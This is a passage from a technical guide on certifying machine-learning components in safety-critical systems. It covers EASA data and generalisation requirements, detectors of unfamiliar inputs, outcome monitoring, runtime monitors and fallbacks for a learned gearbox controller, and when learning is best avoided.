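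EASA asks companies to check that their data sets are complete and representative. One suggested method divides the operating range into boxes and counts the examples in each. In the alarm example, this count would have shown that two of the four input pairs were missing. But with six inputs and ten intervals for each, there are a million boxes, and a data set of 150,000 examples leaves at least 85% of them empty. EASA says assessing completeness mostly requires "extensive expert work and expert judgement".

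The objective on generalisation reads: "The applicant should provide quantifiable generalisation bounds." EASA gives a bound on the gap between the error on n training examples and the error in use. For a model class with VC dimension d, it holds with probability at least 1 − δ:

gap < √( (d × ln(2n/d) + ln(1/δ)) / n )

With d = 10,000, a million examples and δ = 0.05, the gap could be as large as 23 percentage points. Reducing this bound to 1 point would take about 1.2 billion examples. EASA acknowledges that such bounds are often too loose for large networks and suggests using a large test set in the meantime, which gives a bound that doesn't depend on model size.

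The University of York's guidance on robots and autonomous systems is much less specific. Its *Sufficiency of training data* calls for data that are "sufficiently representative" of the operating environment and scenarios. On model choice, *Sufficiency of the learning process* sets the objective that the "learning approach is appropriate to satisfy the defined safety requirements". This covers representation as well as training, but it leaves the engineer to decide what counts as evidence. York's AMLAS method provides templates for the parts of the argument on scope, requirements and data.

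Much of the aviation guidance is still changing. In November 2025, EASA proposed detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in aviation, in response to the European Union's AI Act. *EASA opens first artificial intelligence consultation* (Bailey, 2025) reports that EASA planned a second proposal in 2026 to bring this framework into the regulations for each area of aviation. Comments on a proposed Issue 03 of the concept paper closed on 12 August 2026. This version adds reinforcement learning and systems that can operate with no person present (EASA, 2026).

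The aviation industry is also writing its own standard, called ED-324 in Europe and ARP6983 in the United States. SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), a presentation by the committee, describes a draft limited to supervised models that stop learning before use. The draft also excludes functions at the two most critical levels, A and B. The committee had received about 1,800 comments in one ballot and was aiming to publish in June 2026. EUROCAE's *WG-114*, the European working group's page, still lists the standard as a draft, with a target date of 31 December 2026. A report on reinforcement learning is due in June 2027, so the first edition won't cover a controller like the one in the gearbox example. A separate document, ISO/PAS 8800, covers AI safety in road vehicles.

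### Range checks and unfamiliar inputs

Some assumptions in a safety case are easy to monitor while the system runs. In the gearbox example, an accelerometer can check the slope and a speed sensor can check that the car is moving forwards. Van Wesel and Goodloe recommend catching violations of these assumptions because so many others depend on them.

Checking the range of each input separately can miss unfamiliar combinations. In the alarm example, each input is always 0 or 1, so it passes the check even when the pair never occurred in training. Checking pairs would solve this, but components with many inputs have too many combinations to check.

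Detectors of unfamiliar inputs score how much each input differs from the training data and raise an alarm when the score exceeds a threshold. Lowering the threshold catches more unfamiliar inputs but also produces more false alarms. Suppose a component receives ten inputs per second, of which one in 10,000 is unfamiliar. Its detector misses 5% of the unfamiliar inputs and wrongly flags 1% of the familiar ones. In an hour, it raises about 360 false alarms and three or four correct ones, and it misses an unfamiliar input about once every five and a half hours. About 99 of every 100 alarms are false, so an operator will probably start ignoring them.

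Acting only after several alarms in a row reduces false alarms, but less than one might expect, because successive camera images are very similar. If the detector wrongly flags one image, it will often flag the next.

The safety case should give the detector's miss rate for each kind of unfamiliar input, such as fog or a dirty lens, because no single detector works for every kind. If the detector catches all of 300 independent test cases of one kind, the binomial limit supports a miss rate of at most 1% for that kind. The engineer should also report the miss rate separately for inputs that the model gets wrong, because a detector that uses the same network's internal values may miss those inputs too.

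Even if every input is familiar, the mix can change. A handbook for European space projects, ECSS (2024), warns that this can make a model perform worse by giving it more of the cases it handles badly. Suppose a model is wrong on 20% of difficult inputs and 1% of the rest. If difficult inputs rise from 2% to 30%, its overall error rate rises from 1.4% to 6.7%. Because no individual input is new, the engineer has to compare a batch of recent inputs with the test set to notice the change. This comparison doesn't need labels.

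### Comparing predictions with later outcomes

None of these checks shows whether the model's answers are right. Van Wesel and Goodloe point out that a classifier's output is very hard to verify during operation because the correct label is usually unknown. Sometimes the correct label becomes known later, for example when a technician opens a machine that the model predicted would fail.

Suppose a company approved a model with an error of 1%, and the correct answers for 100 cases arrive each week. After five weeks, it has 500 results and expects about five mistakes. Suppose it investigates if it finds 11 or more mistakes. If the error is still 1%, it will investigate unnecessarily about 1% of the time. If the error has risen to 3%, it will detect the change about 88% of the time. But by then the model will have been in use for at least five weeks with three times the approved error, so the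 safety case has to show that this delay is acceptable.

Acting on a prediction can also hide whether it was right. If operators shut down a machine because of an alarm, nobody finds out whether it would have failed. A company that collects outcomes only from machines left running will learn about missed failures but not about false alarms. It can learn more by inspecting a random sample of the machines it shut down.

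Systems that continue to learn are even harder to monitor. Van Wesel and Goodloe note that a fall in the gearbox controller's reward could mean that learning has become unstable or that the controller is adapting to new conditions. EASA's Issue 02 excludes learning during operation.

### A fallback that works in time

An alarm is useful only if something safer can take over. Van Wesel and Goodloe suggest that the gearbox monitor intercept each action before it happens. If the learned controller tries to shift down from first gear or up from fifth, the monitor rejects the action and makes the controller choose another.

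A monitor sometimes has to check more than the current action. Suppose the controller shifts down at 16.4 metres per second and the engine reaches 6,068 rpm. Shifting straight back up would break the rule against two consecutive shifts, but staying in gear would keep the engine above its limit. The monitor must therefore predict the engine speed and block the downshift, which requires an accurate model of the car.

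The fallback also depends on assumptions. If the monitor and the learned controller use the same engine-speed sensor, a fault in it can make both fail at once. A person taking over needs enough warning and recent practice, and frequent false alarms make both harder to rely on. The safety case should therefore include tests of the whole handover, from the fault until the system is safe.

### When to use learning for only part of the function

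A component doesn't have to learn rules that an engineer can write down, and coding those rules by hand makes the learning problem smaller. Two lines of ordinary code can prevent the gearbox from shifting below first gear or above fifth, and the learned controller then chooses among the remaining actions.

A formula can also limit how much damage a learned part can do. Suppose an aircraft's braking distance in metres is roughly v²/3.6, where v is its landing speed in metres per second. At 60 metres per second, that is 1,000 metres. A network could learn a correction for the runway surface and wind, and ordinary code could keep that correction between 0 and 200 metres. The result would then stay between 1,000 and 1,200 metres, however badly the network performed. The engineer still has to show that the true distance lies in that range, but this claim is about a simple formula rather than a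 network.

Another option is to let the learned component only advise. Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer, in *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification*, describe a small neural network from Collins Aerospace that recommends cruising altitudes to pilots, replacing an algorithm that needs much more computation. The company chose a low-risk function, at level D, in which the pilot makes the final decision. The US Federal Aviation Administration agreed on the evidence needed to approve it, including the network's operating limits, training data and test results. Engineers can also check the network against the older algorithm, much as the hybrid collision-avoidance systems check their networks against a table and keep its entries wherever the network is wrong.

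### When not to use learning

ECSS advises that projects can generally avoid a data-driven approach when equations or other formal models already exist. Its handbook also recommends comparing the total cost of each option, including collecting data and maintaining the model after release. The compressed ACAS Xu tables show that an exact method can sometimes make learning unnecessary.

The handbook suggests estimating the amount of data needed and the irreducible error before a project starts. A project should stop, or change its inputs or target, if the irreducible error is above what the application can tolerate. It should also stop if the data can't separate the wanted behaviour from a dangerous alternative and nobody can collect the missing cases.

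Other projects should stop because nobody can show that the result is safe. If a component must fail no more than once in a billion hours, testing can't demonstrate that rate. The component shouldn't have control without either a proof that covers its whole operating range or an independent safeguard that keeps its mistakes harmless. Similarly, Bezzecchi and colleagues report that EASA will initially not accept machine learning in the two most critical classes of aviation software and hardware.
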